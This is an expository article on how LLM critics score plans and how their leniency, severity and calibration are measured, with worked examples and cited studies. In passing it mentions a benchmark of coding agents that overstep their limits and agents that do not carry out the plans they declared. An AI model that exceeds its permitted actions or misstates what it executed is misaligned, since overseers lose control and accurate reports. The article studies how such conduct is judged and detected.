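# Over-rating and under-rating of plans by LLM critics, and how their scores are calibrated

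## What a critic's satisfaction score says about a plan

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns from a very large body of text to continue and answer text. People now use LLMs to write plans, such as travel itineraries, lesson sequences, maintenance schedules for industrial machines, and lists of steps for a software agent that will search, click and type on its own. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers often use a second LLM, or another call to the same one, to decide whether each plan is good enough. A critic, also called an "LLM judge" or "autograder", is an LLM that receives a plan or other piece of work and returns a judgement.

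The satisfaction score is the number a critic gives for how far a plan meets someone's goals or standards. Other software usually acts on that number without human review, so it matters a good deal whether it is too high or too low. That depends on what the score is supposed to mean, and people use a 5 out of 5 to mean several different things.

### What goes in and what comes out

The critic is given a text containing at least the goal and the plan. Most designs add a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes each score level, and some add a persona, a description of the person who will have to live with the plan. *PersonalPlan* (Wen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses both to rate how well a plan for programming lessons, to be delivered by a team of software tutors, suits a learner. Its critic receives the learner's question, a profile of the learner's skills and background, and the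 plan. The rubric describes levels that a reader could check. For skill match, a 5 requires every stage to fit the learner's declared proficiency, a 3 allows one stage that is too hard or too easy, and a 1 means that two or more stages do not fit.

Critics give their judgments in different forms. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), the model must end with one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, the plan is wrong, or the goal is not reached. *TripTailor* (2025) rates itineraries from 1 to 5, and *TripScore* (2025) rates them from 0 to 100. The critic in *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) returns a completion label, a yes/no flag and a short rationale. Wen and colleagues ask a model which of two plans a learner would prefer, and its answer includes a confidence between 0 and 1.

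A score between 0 and 1 is not always a probability. Wen and colleagues also average three ratings on a 1–5 scale, subtract 1 and divide by 4, so a plan rated 3 on all three gets 0.5. That score is the midpoint of the scale and does not mean that half of such learners would be happy with the plan. Only calibration, which compares scores with actual human ratings or acceptance rates, could give it that kind of meaning.

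A threshold is the cut-off that turns a score into a decision. Endorsement is the critic's acceptance of a plan, either as a direct yes or as a score at or above the threshold. Wen and colleagues use a double threshold to decide which plans enter their dataset. A critic rates each plan from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the plan gets in only if every dimension scores at least 4 and the total is at least 22. A plan with a 4 on every dimension totals 20 and fails, so a passing plan needs a 5 on at least two dimensions. A plan with four 5s and one 3 totals 23 but fails because of the 3. If the required total were 20, the plan with all 4s would pass with no change to the plan or the critic.

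### Four claims behind one number

People who act on a high score may be relying on any of the following claims.

**The plan is valid.** Someone could carry out its steps, and doing so would reach the goal. *Large Language Models for Planning* (Cao, Men and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning problem by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the state following each action, an initial state and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions (a₀, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁). It solves the problem if applying sᵢ₊₁ = T(sᵢ, aᵢ) at each step, starting from the initial state s₀, leads to a final state sₙ that is one of the goal states. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) repeats a textbook distinction between executable and valid plans. A plan is executable if the preconditions of every action hold when that action is taken, and it is valid if it is executable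 and the goal also holds at the end.

An ordinary program can check whether a plan is valid if it has a complete description of the problem. The self-critique prompt above asks a language model to do the same check in prose, action by action. *TREK* (2026), a travel-planning benchmark, scores plans with fixed rules instead, on the ground that LLM judges are unstable and cannot certify that a plan is executable. Some programs check much less than validity. The validator in Ozaki and Patel's system checks that the lists of tasks, agents, dependencies and expected outputs have the same length, that the numbering is consecutive, that each step depends only on earlier ones, and that each named agent exists. Ozaki and Patel acknowledge that a plan can pass all of these checks and still be a bad answer to the request.

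**The plan is good by a rubric.** *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores plans from 0 to 3. The top score requires clear, logical steps that are all necessary and feasible with the available tools. The critic receives the full record of what the agent did, but its prompt forbids using any of that record to rate the initial plan, because the critic is "judging the strategy, not the outcome". Whether the claim is true depends on the rubric's wording, so two critics using different rubrics can score the same plan differently without either making a mistake.

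**A given person would approve of it.** Wen and colleagues prompt a model to choose between plans as a student with a particular profile. They also describe the resulting score as a measure of whether a typical user would be satisfied, which is a claim about a different person. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) instead told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate 100 travel plans as a neutral judge rather than as the traveller. Three human judges rated the same plans for how well they matched a profile and a request, and the model agreed with them closely (an average weighted kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is decent evidence that the model applies such a scale much as an outsider would. But the humans were also working from a profile, so the result does not establish what the traveller would think.

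A critic's score can be a forecast that **the plan will turn out well**. The critic in *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) makes something close to a forecast when it rates, from 1 to 5, how likely a scenario is, what an agent would gain from acting on it and what the action would cost. A score's label doesn't reliably show whether it is a forecast. In *PilotRL* (2025), where such scores help to train agents, a plan's "correctness" rating takes into account how the environment responded when the agent followed the plan, whereas the self-critique prompt uses "correct" for a plan that nobody has tried yet.

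### One trip, four answers

In a hypothetical example, a critic gives a travel plan 5 out of 5. The traveller asked for four days by train for under €900, and her profile mentions a bad knee and a dislike of early starts. The plan costs €860, every train is in the timetable, every museum is open at the stated hour, and the text is clear and pleasant to read. But the plan also requires her to be on a platform at 6:40 each morning and to walk fourteen kilometres on the second day. She dislikes it but goes anyway because the tickets are paid for, and on the third day a rail strike strands her halfway.

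| Claim | Is it true of this plan? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Yes, for the timetable as it stood | Checking trains, opening hours and prices |
| Good by a rubric | Yes, if the rubric covers clarity, variety and budget; no, if it includes walking tolerance | Reading the rubric |
| The traveller approves | No | Asking her |
| Turns out well | No | The trip itself |

The plan is still valid for the original problem, but the strike changed that problem. In the notation above, it changed the transition function, so an action that used to lead from one city to the next no longer does. Whether the strike counts against the critic's forecast depends on what anyone could have known beforehand. If the unions had announced it a week earlier, a critic with access to the news should have given the plan a lower score. If nobody could have foreseen it, a forecast of 90% success was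 perhaps reasonable, and one failed trip does not refute it.

A plan can also please the traveller but be impossible to carry out. A gentler itinerary with late breakfasts, for example, might delight the same traveller but depend on a last train that does not exist.

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same separation in a benchmark for travel-planning agents. Fixed rules check whether an itinerary is executable, then whether it meets explicit requirements such as dates and budget, then whether it fits preferences in the traveller's profile, such as pace. A language model then goes through the itinerary activity by activity from the traveller's point of view and rates things like physical comfort and schedule pressure from 1 to 5. Across 18 models, the agents consistently favoured itineraries that were technically feasible but exhausting. The benchmark does not measure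 real outcomes, since nobody takes the trips. The agent is told about bad weather and closures as new information and has to revise its plan.

### Over-endorsement and under-endorsement

A critic's errors are measured against a reference judgement, which is the human rating, expert verdict or formal check that serves as the standard. Over-endorsement means accepting a plan that the reference judgement rejects, or scoring a plan higher than the reference does. Under-endorsement means rejecting a plan that the reference accepts, or scoring a plan lower. The literature mostly calls over-endorsement leniency and under-endorsement severity or, for yes/no verdicts, false positives and false negatives.

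The 5 for the train trip is over-endorsement if the reference is the traveller's own opinion, but not an error if the reference is a check of the timetable. So calling a critic lenient is incomplete without specifying which of the four claims the reference tests.

The meaning of "false positive" also depends on what counts as a positive. Jia and colleagues treat their critics as fault detectors, so a positive is a reported fault. A false positive is therefore a false alarm, and a false negative is a missed fault, which is over-endorsement. A reader who assumes that a positive is an accepted plan will get the critic's bias backwards.

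### Why a plan is harder to judge than a result

Before a trip, a critic has to simulate the journey from a description to work out whether the traveller will miss a connection. The result also depends on how the plan is carried out, so a critic that reads only the plan has to predict the behaviour of an executor it does not see. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave agents their own plans as text and recorded whether they carried out the steps in the declared order. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, agents built on three different models did so in only 21.5% to 27.4% of runs. Success on that benchmark rose from 0.48 to 0.92 when purpose-built executors enforced the declared structure. A plan can also fail when an agent follows it faithfully, if it suits the task badly.

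Critics can also overlook missing steps. If an itinerary leaves out a required visa, a critic can notice the gap only if it already knows the trip needs one. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) addresses this by giving the critic the best known plan alongside the candidate. The critic then computes recall, the share of the best plan's steps that the candidate contains, so a missing step lowers the score. Most real requests have no such plan to compare against.

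A critic's score may also reflect how fluently a plan is written. Language models write fluently whether or not the steps work. Wen and colleagues warn of circular dependencies and unsuitable tools that are often "hidden in fluent surface plans". *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) found that most of the non-executable plans it examined contained no executable actions, only plausible-looking ones. *TRACE* (2026) had a critic rate travel recommendations, not full plans. Systems built on language models received overall scores of 3.51 to 4.61 out of 5, while systems that fill in templates received 1.32 to 1.51. The paper links the high scores to a known bias toward fluent text, but the template answers also gave worse justifications, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to bias.

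Jia and colleagues made the most direct comparison between judging plans and judging what agents did. They ran the same model five times over the same 59 agent records. Its ratings of how efficiently the agent had worked barely changed from run to run (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.93, where 1 means that the runs agree perfectly). Its ratings of plan quality were the least stable of the six kinds tested, at 0.63. An automated search for a better prompt, which tended to produce finer rubrics, raised that to 0.81, so a fair part of the instability came from loose criteria rather than from anything inherent in plans. Agreement between runs doesn't show that the ratings are correct.

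### What the score decides, and which error costs more

- Accepting: software carries out the plan if the critic endorses it. Over-endorsement usually costs more here, especially when a step is hard to undo, while under-endorsement costs a delay or a human's time.
- Asking for revision: the critic either approves the plan or sends it back with comments. Over-endorsement ends the process with the flaw still inside; under-endorsement costs another round, which is cheap unless the rewrite damages a good plan or the rounds run out.
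- Choosing among plans: the candidate with the highest score wins. An error that falls equally on every candidate does no harm, but over-rating one bad plan can be enough to select it.
- Reporting a benchmark: the average score becomes a published claim about a system. Over-endorsement is the more misleading error when readers take the figure at face value, since it makes an unsolved task look solved; for a ranking, what matters is whether the critic favours some systems over others.
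- Rewarding a model in training: plans with higher scores become more likely. Over-endorsement probably costs more, because training pushes the planner toward whatever the critic over-rates, whereas under-endorsement mostly slows learning.

In a well-known form of the revision loop, the critics are program code rather than language models. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), code checks each draft and reports its faults to the planner, for up to ten rounds. The share of travel requests that GPT-4o solved rose from 8.3% to 23.9%, and the system never released a plan that its checks had rejected. That guarantee comes from the soundness of the checks. If the critic is a language model, the loop stops at the first draft it endorses, even if the endorsement is wrong.

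The entry on training is open to dispute. For reward shaping, Jia and colleagues recommend a critic that names the exact location of a fault with a precision of 0.88 but finds only 41% of the faults, because the faults it reports can be trusted. That treats false alarms, and so under-endorsement, as the worse error. The advice seems sound for filtering a fixed set of examples, where a missed fault only adds a little noise. It is less convincing when the planner keeps changing in response to the score, because training then leaves the missed faults in place or even multiplies them. Wen and colleagues avoid the problem by computing the training reward with rules instead of language-model critics. A plan with circular dependencies or an invalid tool takes a fixed penalty that no amount of personalization can offset.

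## Measuring the two errors

Suppose human reviewers read 200 plans, accept 80 and reject 120. Critic A accepts 72 of the 80 and 48 of the 120. Critic B accepts 56 of the 80 and 24 of the 120. The reviewers' verdicts are the reference judgement, and an accepted plan counts as a positive.

| | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable plans endorsed | 72 | 56 |
| Acceptable plans refused | 8 | 24 |
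| Unacceptable plans endorsed | 48 | 24 |
| Unacceptable plans refused | 72 | 96 |

The usual measures of a critic's errors combine these four counts in different ways, and they do not agree on which critic is better.

### Signed and absolute error

The mean signed error is the average of the critic's score minus the human score:

mean signed error = (1/N) Σ (cᵢ − hᵢ)

Here cᵢ is the critic's score for plan i, hᵢ is the human score and N is the number of plans. If acceptance counts as 1 and refusal as 0, the mean signed error is the critic's endorsement rate minus the humans' acceptance rate. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, call it the offset and report it for both graded and yes/no criteria. Critic A endorses 60% of the plans and the humans accept 40%, so its mean signed error is +0.20. Critic B endorses 40%, so its mean signed error is zero,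 but it makes 24 wrong endorsements and 24 wrong refusals, which cancel in the average.

The mean absolute error, (1/N) Σ |cᵢ − hᵢ|, prevents the cancelling. It is 0.28 for A and 0.24 for B. However, it doesn't show whether a critic rates plans too high or too low. Suppose the reviewers rate the same 200 plans from 1 to 5, giving 50 plans a 2, 70 a 3 and 80 a 4, and accept any plan rated 4 or more. If one critic rates every plan a point higher than the reviewers do and another rates every plan a point lower, both have a mean absolute error of 1. With the same cut-off, the first critic accepts 150 plans and the second accepts none.

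Average signed error and average absolute error can be combined to separate over-rating from under-rating. Half their sum is the average over-rating per plan, and half their difference (absolute minus signed) is the average under-rating. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares the scores of two small open models with human ratings. LLaMA-3-8B had a signed error of +23.04 points and an absolute error of 27.71, or about 25.4 points of over-rating per item and 2.3 of under-rating. Qwen2.5-7B had errors of +9.54 and 18.64, or about 14.1 points of over-rating and 4.5 of under-rating. Over-rating therefore made up almost all of LLaMA's error and about three quarters of Qwen's.

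### Error rates and the base rate

For yes/no verdicts, over-endorsement and under-endorsement each have their own rate:

- true positive rate (TPR) = acceptable plans endorsed ÷ all acceptable plans
- false positive rate (FPR) = unacceptable plans endorsed ÷ all unacceptable plans

The FPR measures over-endorsement, and one minus the TPR measures under-endorsement. Critic A has a TPR of 72/80 = 0.90 and an FPR of 48/120 = 0.40, while critic B has a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.20. A is therefore more lenient and B more severe, which B's net error of zero did not show.

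Someone about to carry out an endorsed plan needs to know the precision of endorsements, the share of endorsed plans that are acceptable. For A this is 72/120 = 0.60, so 40% of its endorsements are wrong. For B it is 56/80 = 0.70. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, the share of acceptable plans in the set. The next table keeps both critics' error rates fixed and changes only the base rate.

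| Acceptable plans in the set | A endorses | A's precision | B endorses | B's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 0.20 | 25% | 0.28 |
| 40% | 60% | 0.60 | 40% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.90 | 60% | 0.93 |

Critic B endorses too many plans when the planner is weak, the right number when 40% of plans are acceptable, and too few when the planner is strong. Nothing about B has changed. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the equation behind this. If x is the true share of positives and y the share that a judge reports, then

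y = TPR · x + FPR · (1 − x)

Solving for x gives an estimate of the true acceptance rate from a biased critic. The equation also implies that a critic shrinks the difference between two planners. If their true acceptance rates differ by Δx, the rates measured with the critic differ by (TPR − FPR) · Δx. Statisticians call TPR − FPR Youden's J, and it is 0.50 for both A and B. If one planner's plans are acceptable 60% of the time and another's 40%, the gap measured with either critic will be 10 points instead of 20.

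Collot and colleagues argue that people should choose judges by J, or by balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges identically. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 model responses broke a safety rule, and one judge caught 76% of the violations while another caught 57%. The second judge had higher plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because violations were rare and it raised fewer false alarms, but the first had the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49. They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy found the judge that best ranked a set of models in 75.2% of them, against 67.5% for plain accuracy. I would not put much weight on the exact margin, because the simulation drew error rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and so included many judges worse than guessing.

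The recommendation suits comparisons between models better than decisions about whether to carry out a plan, because J counts both errors equally. A and B tie at 0.50, yet A lets through twice as many bad plans. The two error rates also may not be fixed properties of a critic. They don't change when only the proportion of bad plans changes, but a stronger planner's bad plans are probably subtler as well as rarer, which would raise the FPR.

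*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure that does separate A from B. It assumes that a judge gives the right verdict with probability P_c and otherwise says "correct" with probability P₊, called its leniency bias. Then TPR = P_c + (1 − P_c)P₊ and FPR = (1 − P_c)P₊. Their difference, J, is therefore P_c, so P₊ = FPR/(1 − J), which is 0.80 for A and 0.40 for B. P₊ is also the base rate at which a critic's net error is zero, which is why B looked unbiased on a set with 40% acceptable plans. For judges marking answers to trivia questions, the paper estimates P₊ at 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for Llama-2 70B.

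### Agreement beyond chance

A critic that rejects all 200 plans without reading them agrees with the reviewers 60% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch found a similar result with real human ratings of assistant replies. A rule that gave constant ratings matched the human label 60.0% of the time, while three LLM judges matched it between 39.2% and 54.6% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for such agreement:

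κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the critic and the reviewers kept their overall acceptance rates but gave verdicts independently. Critic A agrees with the reviewers on 144 plans, so pₒ = 0.72. Its expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so κ = 0.24/0.52, or about 0.46. For critic B, pₒ = 0.76, pₑ = 0.52 and κ = 0.50, while for the critic that rejects every plan, κ = 0.

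The kappas of 0.46 for A and 0.50 for B do not show that A leans towards yes and B does not. Kappa also changes with the share of plans that are acceptable. If that share were 80%, A would score 0.50 and B 0.36, reversing their order even though neither critic's error rates had changed. Thakur and colleagues switched from kappa to Scott's π because of theoretical objections to kappa. Scott's π bases chance agreement on the pooled acceptance rate of critic and humans. It gives A a score of 0.44, slightly below its kappa because π penalises leaning more, but it does not show the direction of the lean either.

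Rare positives cause the most trouble. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compares LLM judges with human annotators on whether coding agents had overstepped their limits. Violations were so rare on some measures that pₑ came close to 1, and several judges had a kappa near or below zero despite high raw agreement. The paper treats these low values as mechanical deflation, but a low kappa can also reflect real errors by the judge. Suppose reviewers accept 4 plans out of 200 and the critic accepts 4 different ones. They agree on 96% of the plans, but kappa is −0.02, which is appropriately low because the critic missed every acceptable plan. Reporting the true positive rate as 0 out of 4 shows both this failure and how few acceptable plans there were to test the critic on.

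Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges choosing between pairs of answers. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations with expert preferences, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but at that rate 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of 0.77. The two figures probably cover different items, because raw agreement leaves out comparisons that people called ties and kappa appears to include them. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the same judge had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.90, about what the formula predicts. Raw agreement does make judges look better than kappa does, but the 34 to 41 points are not a reliable measure of the chance correction.

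### Ranking and score bands

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the critic's ranking of the plans and the humans' ranking. It is 1 when the orders match exactly. The critic that adds a point to every plan has a ρ of 1, and the Pearson correlation between its ratings and the humans' ratings is also 1. But it is poorly calibrated. The plans it rates 4 have a human rating of 3, and with the cut-off at 4 it endorses 70 plans that the reviewers rejected. Quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, falls to 0.56 for this critic and also for the one that subtracts a point.

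Still, a large signed error is fairly easy to correct when the correlation is high. Moving the cut-off from 4 to 5 would make the generous critic's verdicts perfect. But *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* reports a rank correlation with human judgments of only 0.26 for LLaMA-3-8B. Subtracting 23 points from every score would remove that model's average leniency but leave its ranking as poor as before.

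A high correlation between a judge's ranking of systems and the human ranking is weak evidence that the judge can choose between two plans for one request. Thakur and colleagues had judges mark the answers of nine models and then ranked the models by their total marks. With Mistral 7B as the judge, the ranking had a ρ of 0.98 with the human one, although agreement on individual answers was mediocre (a Scott's π of 0.66). Averaging over 400 questions cancels out many errors on single answers, but a choice between two plans for one request involves no such averaging. Thakur and colleagues also found that judges with more than 90% raw agreement could still give a model a total more than 10 points away from the human one.

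A single average can also hide over-rating in one part of the scale and under-rating in another, so it helps to compute signed error separately for each score band. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) does this for a judge that rates how socially biased a model's answers are. People gave higher ratings than the judge where the judge's score was low, and slightly lower ratings where it was high. The top level contained only 3 samples, too few for a reliable average.

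Such a pattern can appear even when the judge does not exaggerate, because the result depends on whose scores define the bands. Of the 80 plans that Critic B endorses, 24 are unacceptable, so it over-rates its own top band by 0.30. Of the 80 plans that the reviewers accept, B refuses 24, so it under-rates the humans' top band by 0.30. Random error alone can produce both results. Bands based on the critic's score show how far someone who receives a given score can rely on it. Bands based on the human rating show how the critic scores good and bad plans, so they are better for detecting compression of scores towards the middle.

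### Stated probabilities

Some critics give a probability instead of a verdict. The probabilities are calibrated if about 70% of the plans given 0.7 turn out to be acceptable, and likewise for other values. To check this, an evaluator sorts the plans into bins by stated probability and compares the average probability in each bin with the share of acceptable plans there. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

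ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |share acceptable in bin b − mean stated probability in bin b|

Suppose critics A and B both state a probability of 0.8 that a plan is acceptable when they endorse it and 0.2 when they refuse it. A endorses 60% of plans. Of the plans it endorses, 60% are acceptable, compared with 10% of those it refuses, so its ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.16. B endorses 40% of plans, and the acceptable shares are 70% and 20%, so its ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.04. If the overall share of acceptable plans falls from 40% to 10%, while the error rates and stated probabilities stay the same, A's ECE rises to 0.37 and B's to 0.25. With fixed error rates, the accuracy of a stated 0.8 depends on how common acceptable plans are, so a critic cannot keep it accurate for two different mixes of plans unless it can detect the difference.

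Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *A-ProS* with critics of computer programs. GPT-4 or GPT-5 wrote solutions to 200 competition problems, and whenever a solution failed, one of three other models wrote a debugging hint. This critic also rated how likely the next attempt was to pass, from 1 ("very unlikely") to 5 ("very likely"). *A-ProS* divided the rating by 5 to get a probability and used five bins.

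| Generator | Critic | ECE | Next attempt accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.366 | 9.6% |
| GPT-5 | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.440 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5 | Codestral-2508 | 0.499 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.398 | 6.5% |
| GPT-4 | Llama-3.3-70B | 0.457 | 5.3% |
| GPT-4 | Codestral-2508 | 0.530 | 4.6% |

Tabassum and colleagues attribute the high ECE values to the low success rates and the floor of the scale, and they use the figures only to compare critics. The floor does contribute. Dividing by 5 turns "very unlikely" into 20%, roughly double the best success rate in the table, so even a critic that answered 1 every time would have an ECE of about 0.10 to 0.15. But the floor leaves most of the error unexplained. Even at the highest confidence level, which converts to 100%, at most 30% to 58% of next attempts passed.

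If the critics were overconfident in every bin, as seems likely from these figures, their average stated confidence equals ECE plus the success rate. For DeepSeek-R1 this is 0.46 with either generator. Its ECE was 0.03 higher with GPT-4 than with GPT-5, and the success rate was lower by almost exactly the same amount, so the critic seems to have stated the same average confidence even though fewer plans succeeded. Rescaling the scores so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 1 would lower its average confidence with GPT-5 to about 0.33, which is still more than three times the success rate. The scale therefore explains only part of the critics' overconfidence.

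The critic that always answers 1 would also have a better ECE than all three real critics, though it cannot tell good hints from bad. Similarly, a critic that gives all 200 plans a probability of 0.4 has an ECE of zero. The Brier score guards against this. It is (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)², where pᵢ is the stated probability and oᵢ is 1 for an acceptable plan and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the score is 0.24 for the critic that always answers 0.4, 0.21 for A and 0.18 for B. The score mixes calibration with the ability to tell plans apart, so a poor value does not show which of the two is at fault.

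A critic's confidence in its own verdict is a separate matter. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to pick the correct answer in each of 350 pairs and state their confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 12 points for Qwen3-235B to 74 for Mistral-Nemo. GPT-4o was right 49.7% of the time, with an ECE of 39 points. Its ECE was 47 points when confidence was measured by repeated sampling and 45 when measured by token probabilities, so the wording of the question does not fully explain the error. Mistral-Nemo was right only 20% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its ECE may come from how the test counted unusable or inconsistent answers.

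A critic can be well calibrated in this sense and still over-endorse plans. Critic A judges 72% of the plans correctly. If it assigned 72% confidence to every verdict, its ECE would be zero because the calculation pools endorsements and refusals, even though only 60% of its endorsements are right, compared with 90% of its refusals. The choice of bins can also hide errors. Qwen3-235B had an average gap of 12 points, but the gap in one bin was 63.5 points. Such a maximum is noisy because a single bin may hold very few cases, but for a plan near the acceptance threshold, the gap in its own bin matters more than the average.

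### What a report on a critic should contain

At a minimum, a report should give both error rates, the signed error in each score band, the base rate of the plans tested, and intervals for all of these. A yes/no critic has only two score bands, endorsed and refused, so all of these figures can be calculated from the four counts in the first table, which fit on one line. The entry for Critic A would be: 40% of plans acceptable; TPR 0.90 (95% interval 0.81 to 0.95); FPR 0.40 (0.32 to 0.49); endorsed plans over-rated by 0.40 on average and refused plans under-rated by 0.10, each with an interval.

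Norman and colleagues propose a different minimum set of checks for judges that compare pairs of answers: a chance-corrected agreement figure, a test with the order of the answers swapped, at least three repeat runs, at least two benchmarks, and a check that a very consistent judge does not just favour one position. These checks are sensible for pairs, but they would not show that a critic accepts too many plans, because a comparison between two answers has no acceptance rate.

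Reporting how far human raters differ from one another also helps. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, compares each judge's severity with the difference between two trained human raters. Severity mattered where people used the scores as absolute values, but correcting for it did not reliably change which judges agreed best with the human scores. Signed error therefore matters most when a decision depends on whether a score passes a threshold.

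The intervals above use the Wilson method, a standard formula for proportions. Critic B's FPR of 0.20 has an interval of 0.14 to 0.28, which does not overlap with A's, so 200 plans are enough to show that A is more lenient. With only 20 acceptable plans, an observed TPR of 0.90 would have an interval of 0.70 to 0.97. The formula assumes that verdicts are independent, but a critic's errors tend to be correlated when it judges the same plan on several criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch handle this by resampling whole items, with all their criteria, 10,000 times. For plan critics, the item to resample is the plan, or the request if several plans answer the same one.

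## Which human judgement the critic should match

All of these measures take the human verdict as given. Critic A endorsed 120 of the 200 plans and had a mean signed error of +0.20. If a more generous group of reviewers had accepted 140 of the plans, the error would have been −0.10, and the same critic verdicts would have counted as harsh instead of lenient. Something very similar happens when researchers compare a real critic with more than one person. Most of the evidence is about critics rating other kinds of work, but the problem lies in the human ratings and would arise for plans too.

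### One critic, several raters

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, tested critics on chatbot replies to people who might be in a mental-health crisis. Two human experts rated a sample of replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), following a written protocol for each type of crisis. Three language models rated the same replies under the same protocol, three times each. The results for two of them were:

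| Critic | Compared with | Rated higher than the expert | Rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Expert 1 | 27.2% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Expert 2 | 19.8% | 25.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Expert 1 | 37.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Expert 2 | 31.6% | 10.4% |

GPT-4o mini over-rated replies relative to the first expert and under-rated them relative to the second. These opposite errors nearly cancel when the two comparisons are averaged (23.5% over-rated, 20.7% under-rated), and Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues concluded from the averages that the model has no systematic bias. A third expert could have shifted the average in either direction. Llama 4 Scout over-rated replies relative to both experts (on average, 34.7% over-rated and 7.1% under-rated), so it is lenient whichever of the two is the reference.

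The paper attributes GPT-4o mini's reversal to the gap between the experts. Expert 1 rated higher than Expert 2 in 33.2% of cases and lower in 6.8%. A critic should therefore over-rate less often against Expert 1, the more generous expert, but both models did so more often. A swapped label somewhere in the results would explain this mismatch, and the reversal would remain whether or not a label was swapped.

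Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also place GPT-4o mini within the natural variation between experts. This is roughly true of how often they disagree, since the model differed from an expert on 43% to 45% of replies and the two experts differed from each other on 40%. But the model's disagreements were more often large. It was more than one point away from an expert on 14% to 17% of replies, while the experts were that far apart on about 5%.

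Dautovi and Wu (2026), in *VeeReview*, faced a harder version of the problem with pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. Their tool decides whether each change comes with evidence that someone has checked it, at four levels from the stated requirement down to individual functions. A language model judges three of the levels and a fixed rule decides the fourth. The label "matched" means that both the work and the evidence for it are present. Two outside raters each assigned 100 labels, covering 25 pull requests at all four levels. They then settled their disagreements in discussion with the first author, who had built the tool.

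| Reference | "Matched" wrongly withheld | "Matched" wrongly awarded | Mean signed error | Apparent bias towards AI-written changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 48 | 12 | −0.36 | −1 point |
| Rater 2 | 16 | 9 | −0.07 | +11 points |
| Settled labels | 30 | 11 | −0.19 | +20 points |

The tool is harsh by all three sets of labels, but about five times as harsh by Rater 1's as by Rater 2's. The last column shows how much the tool's errors favour changes written by AI agents over changes written by people, and even its sign depends on the labels. In this sample, the tool's own verdicts put the agents about 1 point ahead. Rater 1 had them 2 points ahead, Rater 2 had them 10 points behind, and the settled labels had them 19 points behind. The tool's verdicts are the same in all three comparisons, so its apparent bias changes only because the human labels differ.

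The raters agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.154, below the minimum of 0.61 that Dautovi and Wu had set in advance. Dautovi and Wu decline to correct their main results for the bias, which seems right because a correction based on the settled labels would reduce the agents' lead by 20 points, while one based on Rater 1's labels would increase it by one.

### How far agreement with a critic can go

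Weak agreement among people also makes it hard to interpret a correlation between people and a critic. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, used a critic to compare how well sets of policies work against harms such as political manipulation. A language model rewrites a short story about the harm, set about five years ahead, as if the policies were in force. The critic rates both versions for severity, number of people affected and plausibility.

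Six or seven members of the public had rated each of 234 such stories, and their inter-rater reliability averaged 0.07, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Barnett and colleagues then recruited 109 more people, each of whom rated six of 18 stories, giving about 36 ratings per story. On these 18 stories, scores from OpenAI's o3-mini correlated with the human ratings at 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number affected and 0.62 for plausibility.

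A critic can agree this well with people who barely agree with each other because averaging removes much of the noise. If single ratings have reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

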